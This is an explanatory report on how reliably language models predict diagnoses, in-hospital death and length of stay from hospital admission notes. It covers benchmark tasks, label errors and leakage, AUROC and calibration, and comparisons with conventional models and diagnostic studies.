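# Reliability of language models that predict patient outcomes from hospital admission notes

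## What a model is asked to predict from an admission note

Outcome prediction uses the note a clinician writes when a patient enters hospital to estimate the diagnoses at discharge, whether the patient will die in hospital, and how long the stay will last. Doctors have made such estimates for decades with scoring rules, most of which use structured data, the numbers and codes in fixed fields of the record. Language models made it possible to use the text of the admission note instead. The note includes the patient's complaint, history, medications, examination findings and vital signs (temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation). It also includes much that doesn't fit in a fixed field, such as a doctor's doubts about a diagnosis.

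A model that predicts outcomes from admission notes can rank patients well on average and still miss a temperature or a drug that any doctor would notice. Average scores don't show these errors, so evaluators have to look for them individually. They first need to know what text the model received and exactly what it had to predict.

### The admission note

In an invented admission note, a 67-year-old patient is alert, with a temperature of 105.1°F (40.6°C), a heart rate of 124, blood pressure of 88/50, a breathing rate of 26 and an oxygen saturation of 91% on room air. The note includes the phrase "abstinent from alcohol". The history contains "not on anticoagulants" (drugs that slow blood clotting), but the medication list shows warfarin, an anticoagulant.

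The way admission notes are written helps explain contradictions like that. American hospitals must have a history and physical examination on record within 24 hours of admission, and before any surgery or anaesthesia, though an examination from the previous 30 days also counts (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020, *42 CFR 482.24*). Doctors can complete it, as can other qualified licensed staff where state law and hospital policy allow. Nurse practitioners wrote all 70 of the Taiwanese admission notes in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, a study of language models as editors of such notes. The internal medicine notes tended to cover several illnesses, long medication histories, laboratory values and open diagnostic questions, while the surgical notes focused on the planned operation.

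In practice, doctors have much less time to write the note than the legal deadline allows. In *Clinician Perspectives on Unmet Needs for Mobile Technology Among Hospitalists*, a set of interviews with doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients, one doctor estimated that a single admission takes an hour and a half to two hours, including reading the old chart, seeing the patient, entering orders and writing the note. The old chart alone can contain hundreds or thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, and getting records from other hospitals may require a telephone call. One doctor in the interviews conceded that without trainees to help, compiling the history sometimes "just doesn't happen".

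A prediction made at this point could still affect both the patient's care and the hospital's planning. Predicted diagnoses can add to the differential diagnosis, the doctor's list of conditions that might explain the findings. A high predicted risk of death could affect whether the invented patient goes to an ordinary ward or to intensive care. A predicted length of stay helps the hospital plan its beds.

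There is some evidence that early warnings change care, but it comes from before and after admission. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study of a tool used at triage, before an admission note exists. Nurses using the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of alerts that automatically called a hospital's emergency team to patients already admitted. Fewer inpatients died with the alerts in place, but this association does not prove that the alerts saved lives.

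### The 2021 task

For a long time, hardly any admission notes were public. Earlier studies used progress notes from later in the stay, which already record what the doctors decided on arrival. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) instead created admission notes from discharge summaries.

The researchers took their notes from MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. It belongs to MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified record databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers dropped newborns and duplicates, then kept only the sections whose content a doctor would know at admission: chief complaint, present illness, medical history, medications on admission, allergies, physical examination, family history and social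 history. Doctors checked the choice of sections. This left 48,745 notes averaging 396 words, but their length varied widely.

From each note a model has to predict four things.

| Target | Form of the answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Any number of codes | 1,266 codes |
| Procedures | Any number of codes | 711 codes |
| Death in hospital | Yes or no | 5,136 deaths, 43,609 survivals |
| Length of stay | One of four classes | Up to 3 days: 5,596; 3 to 7 days: 16,134; 7 to 14 days: 13,391; over 14 days: 8,488 |

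The codes come from ICD-9, an international classification that hospitals used for billing. To limit their number, van Aken and colleagues shortened each code to three digits, so malignant and benign hypertensive renal disease (403.0 and 403.1) both become 403. Even so, most codes are rare, and only 1,031 of the 1,266 diagnosis codes occur in the test set. The four length-of-stay classes add up to 43,609, which equals the number of survivals, so the length-of-stay target evidently leaves out patients who died.

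The researchers made these notes by cutting down discharge summaries, which the hospital updates during the stay and closes at its end, so no clinician wrote them in this form at the bedside. Some still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", which could only have been written after the event and which the researchers had to filter out. Filtering by words catches the obvious cases, but it cannot catch a history that a doctor reworded once the diagnosis was clear. The notes also come only from intensive care, where about one patient in ten died, so a model trained on them has seen few of the milder cases common on an ordinary ward.

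Doctors also reviewed 20 randomly chosen cases to see how the best model would perform in practice. The paper reports that the model had trouble with vital values, negation and inconsistent data.

### Encoder models and generative models

The models of 2021 were encoder models, which turn text into numbers and use them to predict outcomes from a fixed set. Researchers usually start from BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT-type models take at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and van Aken and colleagues cut off the rest of the note. If the examination comes near the end of a long note, the vital signs may be cut.

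The network then turns the tokens into one list of numbers, h, that represents the whole note. For a yes-or-no outcome a final layer typically multiplies h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For diagnoses, the layer computes one probability per code, so the invented patient would receive 1,266 probabilities. The model processes 105.1 as tokens like any others, and it has to learn from training that the number is a temperature and a dangerous one.

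That training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, usually by predicting hidden words. Van Aken and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether a snippet from the admission part of a record and one from a discharge part belonged to the same patient. They used medical articles, split into symptoms and outcomes, for the same purpose. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model learns from notes with known outcomes, separately for each of the four targets.

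A generative model works differently. It receives a written prompt and answers with text, one token at a time. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, show what this looks like for prediction. Their prompt contains an instruction, the patient's notes so far and a question in plain English, such as whether the patient will need dialysis during this admission. The answer is a probability, with reasoning alongside it. A new outcome needs only a new question. The model they used, gpt-oss-120b, took up to 16,000 tokens, which leaves ample room for an admission note. (Their notes came from MIMIC-III and ran up to a random point in the stay, so this was not a test of admission.)

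With prompting alone, that model did barely better than giving the same answer to every question. Turtel and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. The prompted model scored 0.199, while answering 24.8% every time, the rate at which the events occurred in the training set, scored 0.200. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the model with 6,400 questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and an answer with stated probability p earned log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. This rule penalizes confident errors most, since a stated risk of 90% for an event that never happens loses 2.3 points, while one of 60% loses 0.9. After training, the Brier score fell to 0.145.

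GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, reached 0.146 with no such training. The gap between 0.145 and 0.146 is not meaningful, because there were only 500 test questions and another language model had determined their answers from the later notes. But the similar scores illustrate why practice has moved towards generative models, since a hospital that can get a usable estimate from a prompt doesn't need to collect thousands of labelled cases first.

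*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small specialised clinical models, with 345 million parameters, clearly beat large general models that worked from a prompt, even when the specialised models had few labelled cases to learn from. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared generative models, testing 95 of them on 87 tasks from real clinical text in nine languages, including triage, diagnosis and prognosis. Many of the medically specialised models did worse than newer general ones. Adding five worked examples to the prompt helped 91 of the 95 models and raised the best average score from 44.8 to 55.5 out of 100. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly did not help. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and the average covers far more than outcome prediction, so 55.5 is a poor guide to how well a current model would do with an admission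 note.

Generative models also add a step between the note and the prediction. *ReMedi* (2026) has a model write a rationale and then predict death, readmission or length of stay. It has to check that the two agree, because a rationale can point to readmission while the final answer is no. Its input is structured MIMIC-IV codes converted to text, not notes. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* used admission notes from the first 24 hours, but only to list the patient's symptoms. Its prompt includes an instruction to leave out anything the patient denies. An encoder model takes no such instruction, so it has to learn negation from examples.

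### NYUTron, an encoder model inside a hospital

NYUTron, from NYU Langone Health in New York, is the best-known attempt to use an encoder model in a hospital. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They pretrained a BERT-type model with 109 million parameters on 7.25 million of the health system's own notes (4.1 billion words) and fine-tuned it for five tasks.

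Two of those tasks match the 2021 targets, and for these NYUTron used genuine admission notes from the whole hospital system. It reached an AUROC of 94.9% for death in hospital and 78.7% for length of stay, which was divided into four classes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. On both tasks, NYUTron beat models that used structured data. Its test notes were written later than its training notes, which makes the test harder and fairer than one on a random sample. Like van Aken's models, it processed only the first 512 tokens of a note. Jiang and colleagues equate this with roughly 400 words, about the length of an average note in the 2021 task. When they shortened long discharge notes further, NYUTron's readmission predictions got worse.

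The admission-time predictions scored well on retrospective data but were not tested live. The live trial, from January to April 2022, instead tested whether NYUTron could predict at discharge which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron read 29,286 discharge notes as doctors signed them. It caught 82% of the 3,271 readmissions, but only about one flag in five was right, and it flagged about 13,000 patients, nearly half of those discharged. The trial did not try to change anyone's care. When the paper came out, NYU Langone Health said in *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* that its hospitals were using the tool to predict readmission, to support clinical judgment rather than replace it.

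Jiang and colleagues preferred an encoder partly because a generative model's output depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. Hospitals later adopted generative models anyway, though mostly for tasks other than predicting patient outcomes.

### What hospitals use in 2026

Hospitals still largely predict outcomes at admission without language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the newest national figures. It surveyed 2,203 American hospitals in 2025 and found that 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients. These tools are mainly older risk scores, which tend to use structured data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the previous year's survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive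 AI got some of it from the company that supplied their record system.

In a survey by Richwine and colleagues, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the 2024 rate. The survey asked about eight specifically generative uses, which did not include outcome prediction. The most common, at 73%, was software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the conversation with the patient. A language model may therefore already have written part of the note that a second model would use for its prediction. The survey's clinical decision support category, at 54%, can involve generative or other AI and may include some outcome prediction.

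*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of a single hospital system. It describes Stanford's ChatEHR, which lets staff put questions to a generative model that is given the patient's whole record. Stanford opened it to all its physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and about 1,075 people became regular users. Summaries made up 30% of queries and searches of the record another 28%. The system also runs fixed tasks, such as screening inpatients for transfer to a unit for less severe cases, which frees beds. The task closest to outcome prediction flags patients who may be suitable for hospice care. When staff checked summaries from the pilot by hand, the typical errors included confused laboratory values and vital signs.

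In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot reports steady use of a built-in assistant for finding information and writing documents. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs a large open-weight model on its own closed network, but *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes connecting the model to patient records as the next step.

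Doctors already use language models without waiting for a formal prediction tool. Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 hospital doctors at eight American institutions for *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*. Two thirds had used a language model in clinical work, and more than three quarters of those had asked it about diagnosis or management. The most popular tool was OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant. The trade publication HIT Consultant reported that Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has since built it into its record system for physicians, nurses, pharmacists and therapists. A doctor who describes a new patient to such a tool and asks what is wrong is getting a kind of outcome prediction, but without an AUROC or a list of 1,266 codes.

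### What could go wrong with the invented patient

Any kind of model may misread a vital sign in the 67-year-old's note, or read them all correctly and still predict much the same risk of death as it would for a patient with a normal temperature and blood pressure.

A model may also misjudge risk factors, which are facts about a patient that change the chance of an outcome. An age of 67, for example, should raise the predicted risk of death somewhat. "Abstinent from alcohol" should not lead to a diagnosis of alcohol dependence, although the word "alcohol" often appears near that diagnosis in other patients' notes. The phrase is ambiguous even to a human reader, because doctors also use it for people who used to drink heavily.

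The history and the medication list disagree about warfarin. A model may follow either one without mentioning the disagreement, and its estimate of the risk of bleeding will depend on which one it follows. The note alone can't resolve this, however skilled the model is with text, because the record may be out of date. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, points out that patients stop taking medicines without anyone recording it. Somebody has to ask the patient, who is awake and able to answer.

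## Checking the labels and the overall score

An evaluator scores a model by comparing its predictions with labels, the recorded outcomes that count as correct answers. Labels for death and length of stay come from the hospital's administrative record and are usually right. Labels for diagnoses come from billing codes, which are much less complete.

### Missing billing codes

Under-coding means that a diagnosis is in the record but missing from the billing codes that serve as labels. Doctors reviewed 20 cases for van Aken and colleagues and found signs of an uncoded diagnosis or procedure in 60% of them. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Searle and colleagues had already estimated in 2020 that MIMIC-III was up to 35% under-coded. The coding was also inconsistent. Staff puncture a blood vessel in nearly every intensive care patient, but only some records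 include the code for it. Models have only the codes to learn from, so they can't assume the puncture happened, as a doctor would, when the code is missing.

A model that correctly predicts an uncoded diagnosis loses marks for it. How much it loses depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease and that coders miss 350 of them at random. Suppose also that the model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it 90% of the time, a true AUROC of 0.90. The 350 uncoded patients now make up 3.7% of the 9,350 patients whose label is "no disease". The model has no reason to rank a coded patient above an uncoded one, so it gets those pairs right only half the time:

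measured AUROC = 0.963 × 0.90 + 0.037 × 0.50 = 0.885

That is a small loss. If half of all patients had the disease and coders missed the same share of cases, an equally good model would have a measured AUROC of about 0.80.

Missing codes distort other measures more. If the model flagged exactly the 1,000 patients with the disease, the labels would make 350 of those correct flags look wrong. Coders also probably don't miss cases at random. If they tend to skip mild or secondary conditions, a model trained on their codes learns to predict the conditions the hospital bills for, which differ somewhat from the conditions patients have.

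In 85% of the reviewed cases, the doctors found at least one prediction that counted as wrong but that they considered medically reasonable. This doesn't mean that most of the model's errors were medically reasonable, because a model that chooses from 1,266 codes has many chances to make at least one reasonable guess per patient.

Under-coding explains some of these predictions. Others were reasonable guesses about a patient whose illness then took a different course, or were based on notes with too little information to support a single interpretation. Only under-coding is a fault in the labels. If a model predicts pneumonia and the patient turns out to have heart failure, the prediction is wrong even if pneumonia was a reasonable possibility for the doctor to consider.

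An evaluator can separate these cases by asking clinicians to read a sample of the notes where the model and the label disagree. The clinicians should write down their own diagnoses before they see the model's, since a plausible suggestion is easy to agree with. Newer benchmarks need the same check. Wu and colleagues took the answers for BRIDGE from the original datasets, and some of them come from structured data linked to the records.

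### Information from after admission

Leakage is information in a model's input that would not have existed at the time of the prediction. It makes a model look better than it is, unlike under-coding, which usually makes it look worse. Admission notes extracted from discharge summaries carry this risk because whoever wrote the summary already knew the outcome.

Leakage can also happen during pretraining. One of the models in the 2021 comparison, DischargeBERT, started from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical research articles. It was then trained on all the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, including those used to create the test notes. DischargeBERT reached an AUROC of 84.51% for death in hospital, against 82.55% for BioBERT. It also beat van Aken and colleagues' own best model, and they attributed this to its exposure to the test data. Some of the gain may have come from training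 on clinical language in general, but the scores don't show how much.

Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025) also used MIMIC-III in *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling*, but they were stricter about which notes they included. They left out discharge summaries and any notes written after the outcome, and kept doctors' notes from during the stay. Without training on the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached an AUROC of only 0.51 for death in hospital, and two medical language models reached 0.51 and 0.53. The researchers' own system, which combined notes with structured data, reached 0.92.

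These numbers don't show that leakage explains the better scores in other studies. For each language model, the reported AUROC equals the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals it predicted correctly, which is how AUROC works out when the only scores are yes and no. The medical model MedGemma answered yes for almost everyone. It was right for 99% of the patients who died and 2% of those who survived, which averages to about 0.51 even if the model could have ranked the patients well. Claude's result is more worrying because it answered yes for 13% of the patients who died and 12% of those who survived, so its answers barely distinguished the two groups.

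The 0.92 may also be too high. The structured data included diagnoses and procedures from the stay, and in MIMIC these are billing codes, which the hospital assigns after discharge. Datta and colleagues may therefore have removed leakage from the text but left some in the codes. Anyone evaluating a model for use at admission has to check when each input, including the structured data, entered the record. Genuine admission notes, like those used for NYUTron, avoid most of this problem.

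### Diagnoses already in the note

Most of the coded diagnoses in the 2021 task already appear in the admission text. Many are chronic diseases such as diabetes, and others were identified earlier, for example in the emergency department. A model can get these right by extracting them from the text, which saves a coder time but gives the doctor no new information.

Van Aken and colleagues therefore marked which diagnoses each note mentions and scored mentioned and unmentioned diagnoses separately. The AUROC was 87.10% for mentioned diagnoses, 82.35% for unmentioned ones and 83.54% overall. The model scored well above chance even on unmentioned diagnoses, so it was doing more than copying diagnoses from the note.

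But the 82.35% also reflects more than foresight, because a note can imply a diagnosis without naming it. The invented patient's warfarin, for example, suggests an irregular heartbeat or an earlier blood clot, even if the note mentions neither. Hints left over from the discharge summary could also have raised the score.

The 87.10% is lower than one might expect for diagnoses mentioned in the text. One reason may be that a mention is not always a current diagnosis of the patient, as in "no history of diabetes" or a reference to the mother's diabetes. Under-coding adds to the problem, because a correct diagnosis in the note may have no code.

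### The 2021 scores

These are the AUROC scores, in percent, of four models from the 2021 study. CORe, van Aken and colleagues' own model, is BioBERT with extra pretraining on admissions and outcomes.

| Model | Diagnoses | Procedures | Death in hospital | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 75.87 | 77.47 | 79.15 | 65.83 |
| BERT | 82.08 | 85.84 | 81.13 | 70.40 |
| BioBERT | 82.81 | 86.36 | 82.55 | 71.59 |
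| CORe | 83.54 | 87.65 | 84.04 | 72.53 |

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the gaps between them are still useful. The word-count model represents each note by 200 distinctive words and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "abstinent from alcohol" from the same words in another order. It still scored 79.15% for predicting death, less than five points behind CORe. Van Aken and colleagues infer that most notes contain clear hints of a raised risk of death. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the note.

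The diagnosis score averages the AUROCs of all the codes with equal weight, so a code that applies to only one test patient counts as much as the code for high blood pressure. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model does for a typical patient.

CORe also did reasonably well on notes from a different collection. Without further training, it reached 81.15% on 1,118 notes, though only for five diagnoses.

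Length of stay was the hardest target for every model. Much of what determines it happens after admission, such as a complication or a slow recovery. Some of it isn't medical, and van Aken and colleagues give the patient's insurance as an example. A patient who is well enough to leave may also wait days for a place in a nursing home. The admission note rarely has anything about this.

Generative models had the same difficulty early on. In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes of patients about to have surgery. Its best estimates of the hospital stay were off by 4.5 days on average, compared with 5.4 days for guessing the mean for everyone, a difference Chung and colleagues did not consider clinically significant. For time in the recovery room, every prompt they tried did worse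 than guessing the mean. The model tended to give round numbers and rarely predicted more than 180 minutes.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC compares patients who died with patients who survived, and its weakness is easier to see when it is computed as an average. Each patient who died gets a position between 0 and 1, equal to the share of survivors with a lower score (a tied survivor counts as half). AUROC is the average of these positions.

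Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions with 500 deaths, and a model has an AUROC of 0.85. On average, then, a patient who died ranks above 85% of the survivors. Now suppose that ten of the patients who died had an extreme fever, and that the model ranks all ten at the very bottom instead of at the average position of 0.85. The AUROC falls by

10/500 × 0.85 = 0.017

The model got all ten of these patients as wrong as possible, which lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.833. This drop is about the same size as the 2021 gap between BioBERT and CORe in predicting death. It is also within the margin of error, because with 500 deaths, chance alone can move an AUROC of 0.85 by about 0.02 in either direction.

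Ranking the ten patients at the bottom is the worst case. A model that ignored temperature would more likely leave them somewhere in the middle. At a position of 0.5, they would lower the AUROC by only 10/500 × 0.35 = 0.007.

Improving the average will not fix this, because these patients are too few to affect it. An evaluator has to look at them separately or run a counterfactual test, changing the temperature in a note and checking whether the predicted risk changes as it should.

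### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If a model halved every risk it predicted, its AUROC would stay the same, but a patient's predicted risk of 40% would become 20%. A hospital that sends patients above 30% to intensive care would no longer send that patient.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. To check it, an evaluator groups patients by predicted risk and counts the outcomes in each group. If a model is well calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of death of about 20% will die. A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. For example, if 5% of all patients die, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated overall.

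A calibration check sometimes reveals an error that AUROC does not. Suppose the model predicts five deaths among the 1,000 patients with the lowest scores. If that group also includes the ten patients with extreme fever, about 15 will die, which is too many to be due to chance.

Recent results show how much a model's ranking performance and calibration can differ. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The model was given discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, so the study did not test prediction from admission notes. The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the answer for death as its risk score, and tested it on 5,666 records.

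The average AUROC over 11 types of cancer was 0.828 with one wording of the prompt and 0.858 with another. Both are respectable scores, but with a cut-off of 50%, the model predicted death for 69% of patients with the first wording and 36% with the second, while 16% actually died. Its predictions with the first wording were right 46.9% of the time, whereas predicting that every patient would survive would have been right 83.6% of the time.

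Zhan and colleagues then added five other patients' summaries and outcomes to the prompt. Predictions of death fell to 18%, and accuracy rose to almost 83%. But the ranking got worse, and AUROC was about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than for the better prompt without examples. It made little difference whether the examples were similar patients or random ones. The examples had mostly made the model predict death less often, and the researchers got an even higher accuracy, 86.5%, by dropping the examples and moving the cut-off. In benchmarks such as BRIDGE, some of the gains from worked examples could have the same cause when the measure depends on a cut-off.

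Even 86.5% accuracy should not impress a hospital much, because when deaths are rare a model can miss many of them and still be right about most patients. At the new cut-off, the model predicted death for just 8.9% of patients, so it would have missed nearly half the deaths even if all those predictions had been right. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.227 to 0.144 when the model was given similar patients as examples, but simply giving each patient the average death rate for their type of cancer would have scored about 0.13.

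An evaluator also has to check what share of the patients in the test set died. Chung and colleagues balanced their sample for predicting death in hospital, so half the patients in it had died. With 20 worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo flagged at least 93% of the patients who died and correctly cleared 81% of the survivors. More than four in five of its flags in that sample were right. On a ward where 2% of patients die, only about one flag in eleven would be right at the same rates.

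The usual remedy for poor calibration is to adjust the scores using the hospital's own data. If a model ranks patients well but predicts too many deaths, it only needs its predicted rates corrected to match the observed ones, which doesn't change the ranking. This requires labelled local cases, though probably far fewer than training a model from scratch, and it assumes the labels are correct. If coders missed 35% of the cases of a disease, a model adjusted to their codes would give risks about a third too low.

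### Generative models against conventional ones

A conventional model is usually trained on data from the hospital's own patients, but a prompted generative model is not. The resulting difference in performance depends on the outcome being predicted and the type of input.

On text, there may be hardly any gap between language models and conventional classifiers. Zhan and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on between 264 and 1,733 labelled discharge summaries for each type of cancer. Qwen3-8B, with the better prompt and no examples, ranked patients about as well as these classifiers. However, one of them was a simple model based on word frequencies, which is a modest baseline.

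On structured data, generative models have done clearly worse. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared 15 language models with six conventional ones on seven outcomes, using intensive care patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The input was not the admission note. It was structured data, including vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours, which the researchers turned into sentences for the language models. The language models were typically 10 to 20% behind. These are the best AUROC scores of each group on MIMIC-III for five of the outcomes:

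| Outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

The gap is small for death and large for a long stay, probably because the signs of approaching death are much the same everywhere and well documented in the medical literature, while length of stay depends on how a particular hospital works. A conventional model can learn that hospital's practices from data on past patients, which a prompted model lacks.

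The oddest results are for readmission, where 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, so on average they ranked patients in the wrong order. The label may be the cause. Wang and colleagues define readmission as another admission within 30 days of discharge, and they don't mention removing patients who died in hospital, who made up 27% of the sample. If those patients were kept, they all count as "not readmitted". A model that assigns a higher readmission risk to sicker patients would then wrongly rank many who died above those who were readmitted, while a model trained on the data could learn how these deaths were labelled.

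The comparison may understate or overstate the conventional models' lead. They ran with default settings, and tuning might have widened it. But the inputs included codes for diagnoses and procedures, and if some of these dated from the end of the stay, the trained models were better able to use them. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026. Numbers in fixed fields suit conventional models, so the results don't show how the two kinds would compare on the text of an admission note.

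In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (September 2026), Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues asked a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, how long cancer patients would live. They turned structured data into a short description of each patient, and the model gave the probability that the patient would be alive at each of 21 points over ten years. They compared its predictions with those of a random survival forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, which they trained separately for each of five types of cancer in two groups of patients. This study, too, did not test predictions made at hospital admission.

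GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was close to that of the trained forest model. In one of the groups, its average error for the most common form of lung cancer was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer in the same group, it did slightly better than the forest, at 5.52 years against 6.58, though its predictions were still imprecise.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, using the c-index, which extends AUROC to survival times. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. GPT-5.6-Sol had a lower c-index than the forest for every type of cancer in both groups. Even for prostate cancer, where its average error was smaller than the forest's, its c-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82. This is possible because average error doesn't measure ranking. A model that gave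 every patient the typical survival time for their cancer could have a tolerable average error, but its c-index would be 0.5, no better than chance.

GPT-5.6-Sol's calibration was mostly poor as well. The researchers tested whether the predicted probabilities of survival fitted the actual times of death. GPT-5.6-Sol failed for eight of the ten combinations of cancer and patient group, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the model passed for the other two. The forest passed for all five types of cancer in one group. GPT-5.6-Sol also underestimated survival more over longer periods, which matters if patients ask such a model how long they have left.

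These studies suggest that a prompted model can be a reasonable starting point for ranking patients by risk of death. They give no reason to trust its predicted probabilities before the hospital has checked them on its own patients, or to expect it to predict length of stay well. A hospital with enough labelled cases to train a conventional model should at least compare the two on the same patients.

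### Diagnosis by asking questions

Generative models look much stronger in some other medical tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for the company's MAI-DxO system, which were published in *Science* on October 22. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

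Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 doctors in an earlier version of the study could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, and that 21 was too few for broad conclusions. The newer figures answer part of this criticism. With references, the doctors did considerably better but still solved fewer than half as many of the difficult cases as the system did. The comparison still did not include teams of specialists, which hospitals often use for cases this hard.

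*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, describes how the simulation works. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't include, the second model makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one that objects to expensive tests.

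This differs from predicting from a fixed admission note. In the simulation, a model can query the patient's temperature and receive a single clear number. In a note, the temperature may be missing or hard to spot in a long paragraph, and the model has to predict from the note as written. The simulated answers are also designed to be consistent with one another, so a record like the invented patient's, which lists warfarin but also includes "not on anticoagulants", would never come up.

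The simulation also scores only whether the final diagnosis is right. A disease is already present when the patient arrives, so the right test can reveal it. Death in hospital and length of stay lie in the future, where no question or test can settle them, and a model can at best give a good probability. Every case in the journal's series also has an answer that doctors eventually found, while an ordinary ward has many patients with common illnesses and some who go home without a clear diagnosis. The share of correct answers in the simulation therefore can't predict the share on a ward.

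But asking questions can't fully explain the strong results, because a language model has also done well when it worked from real records and couldn't order tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, also in *Science*, that used actual emergency patients. In one case, an OpenAI model correctly suspected from the records that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the patient's illness. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, against 55% for doctors. The emergency part of the study had only 76 cases, so the difference is about nine patients.

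This is better evidence about diagnosis from an admission note than the simulation is, because the text was real and the model could not add to it. It doesn't cover the risk of death or the length of stay. The model could also average 67% and still ignore a dangerous temperature in the few patients who have one.

Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently.

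## Testing whether the model reads vital signs correctly

Even a model with a good average score may misread the invented patient's heart rate. This is easy to test because the one right answer, 124, doesn't depend on a billing code. The evaluator can ask a generative model for the heart rate. An encoder model can't answer questions, so the evaluator can only check that the vital signs come before the 512-token cut-off, then run a counterfactual test.

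### From digits to a measurement

A program called a tokenizer splits the note into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging the neighbouring characters that most often occur together in a large body of text. This works well for words, but it can split similar numbers very differently. In an example from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 12345 is common enough to have its own token, while 12346 becomes 123 and 46.

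Newer models split numbers more regularly. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while Meta's newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The heart rate of 124 is therefore three tokens in Qwen and one in the newer Llama models. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists the number-splitting method for many open model families but leaves out proprietary ones, so a hospital that uses a proprietary model may not know how it splits numbers.

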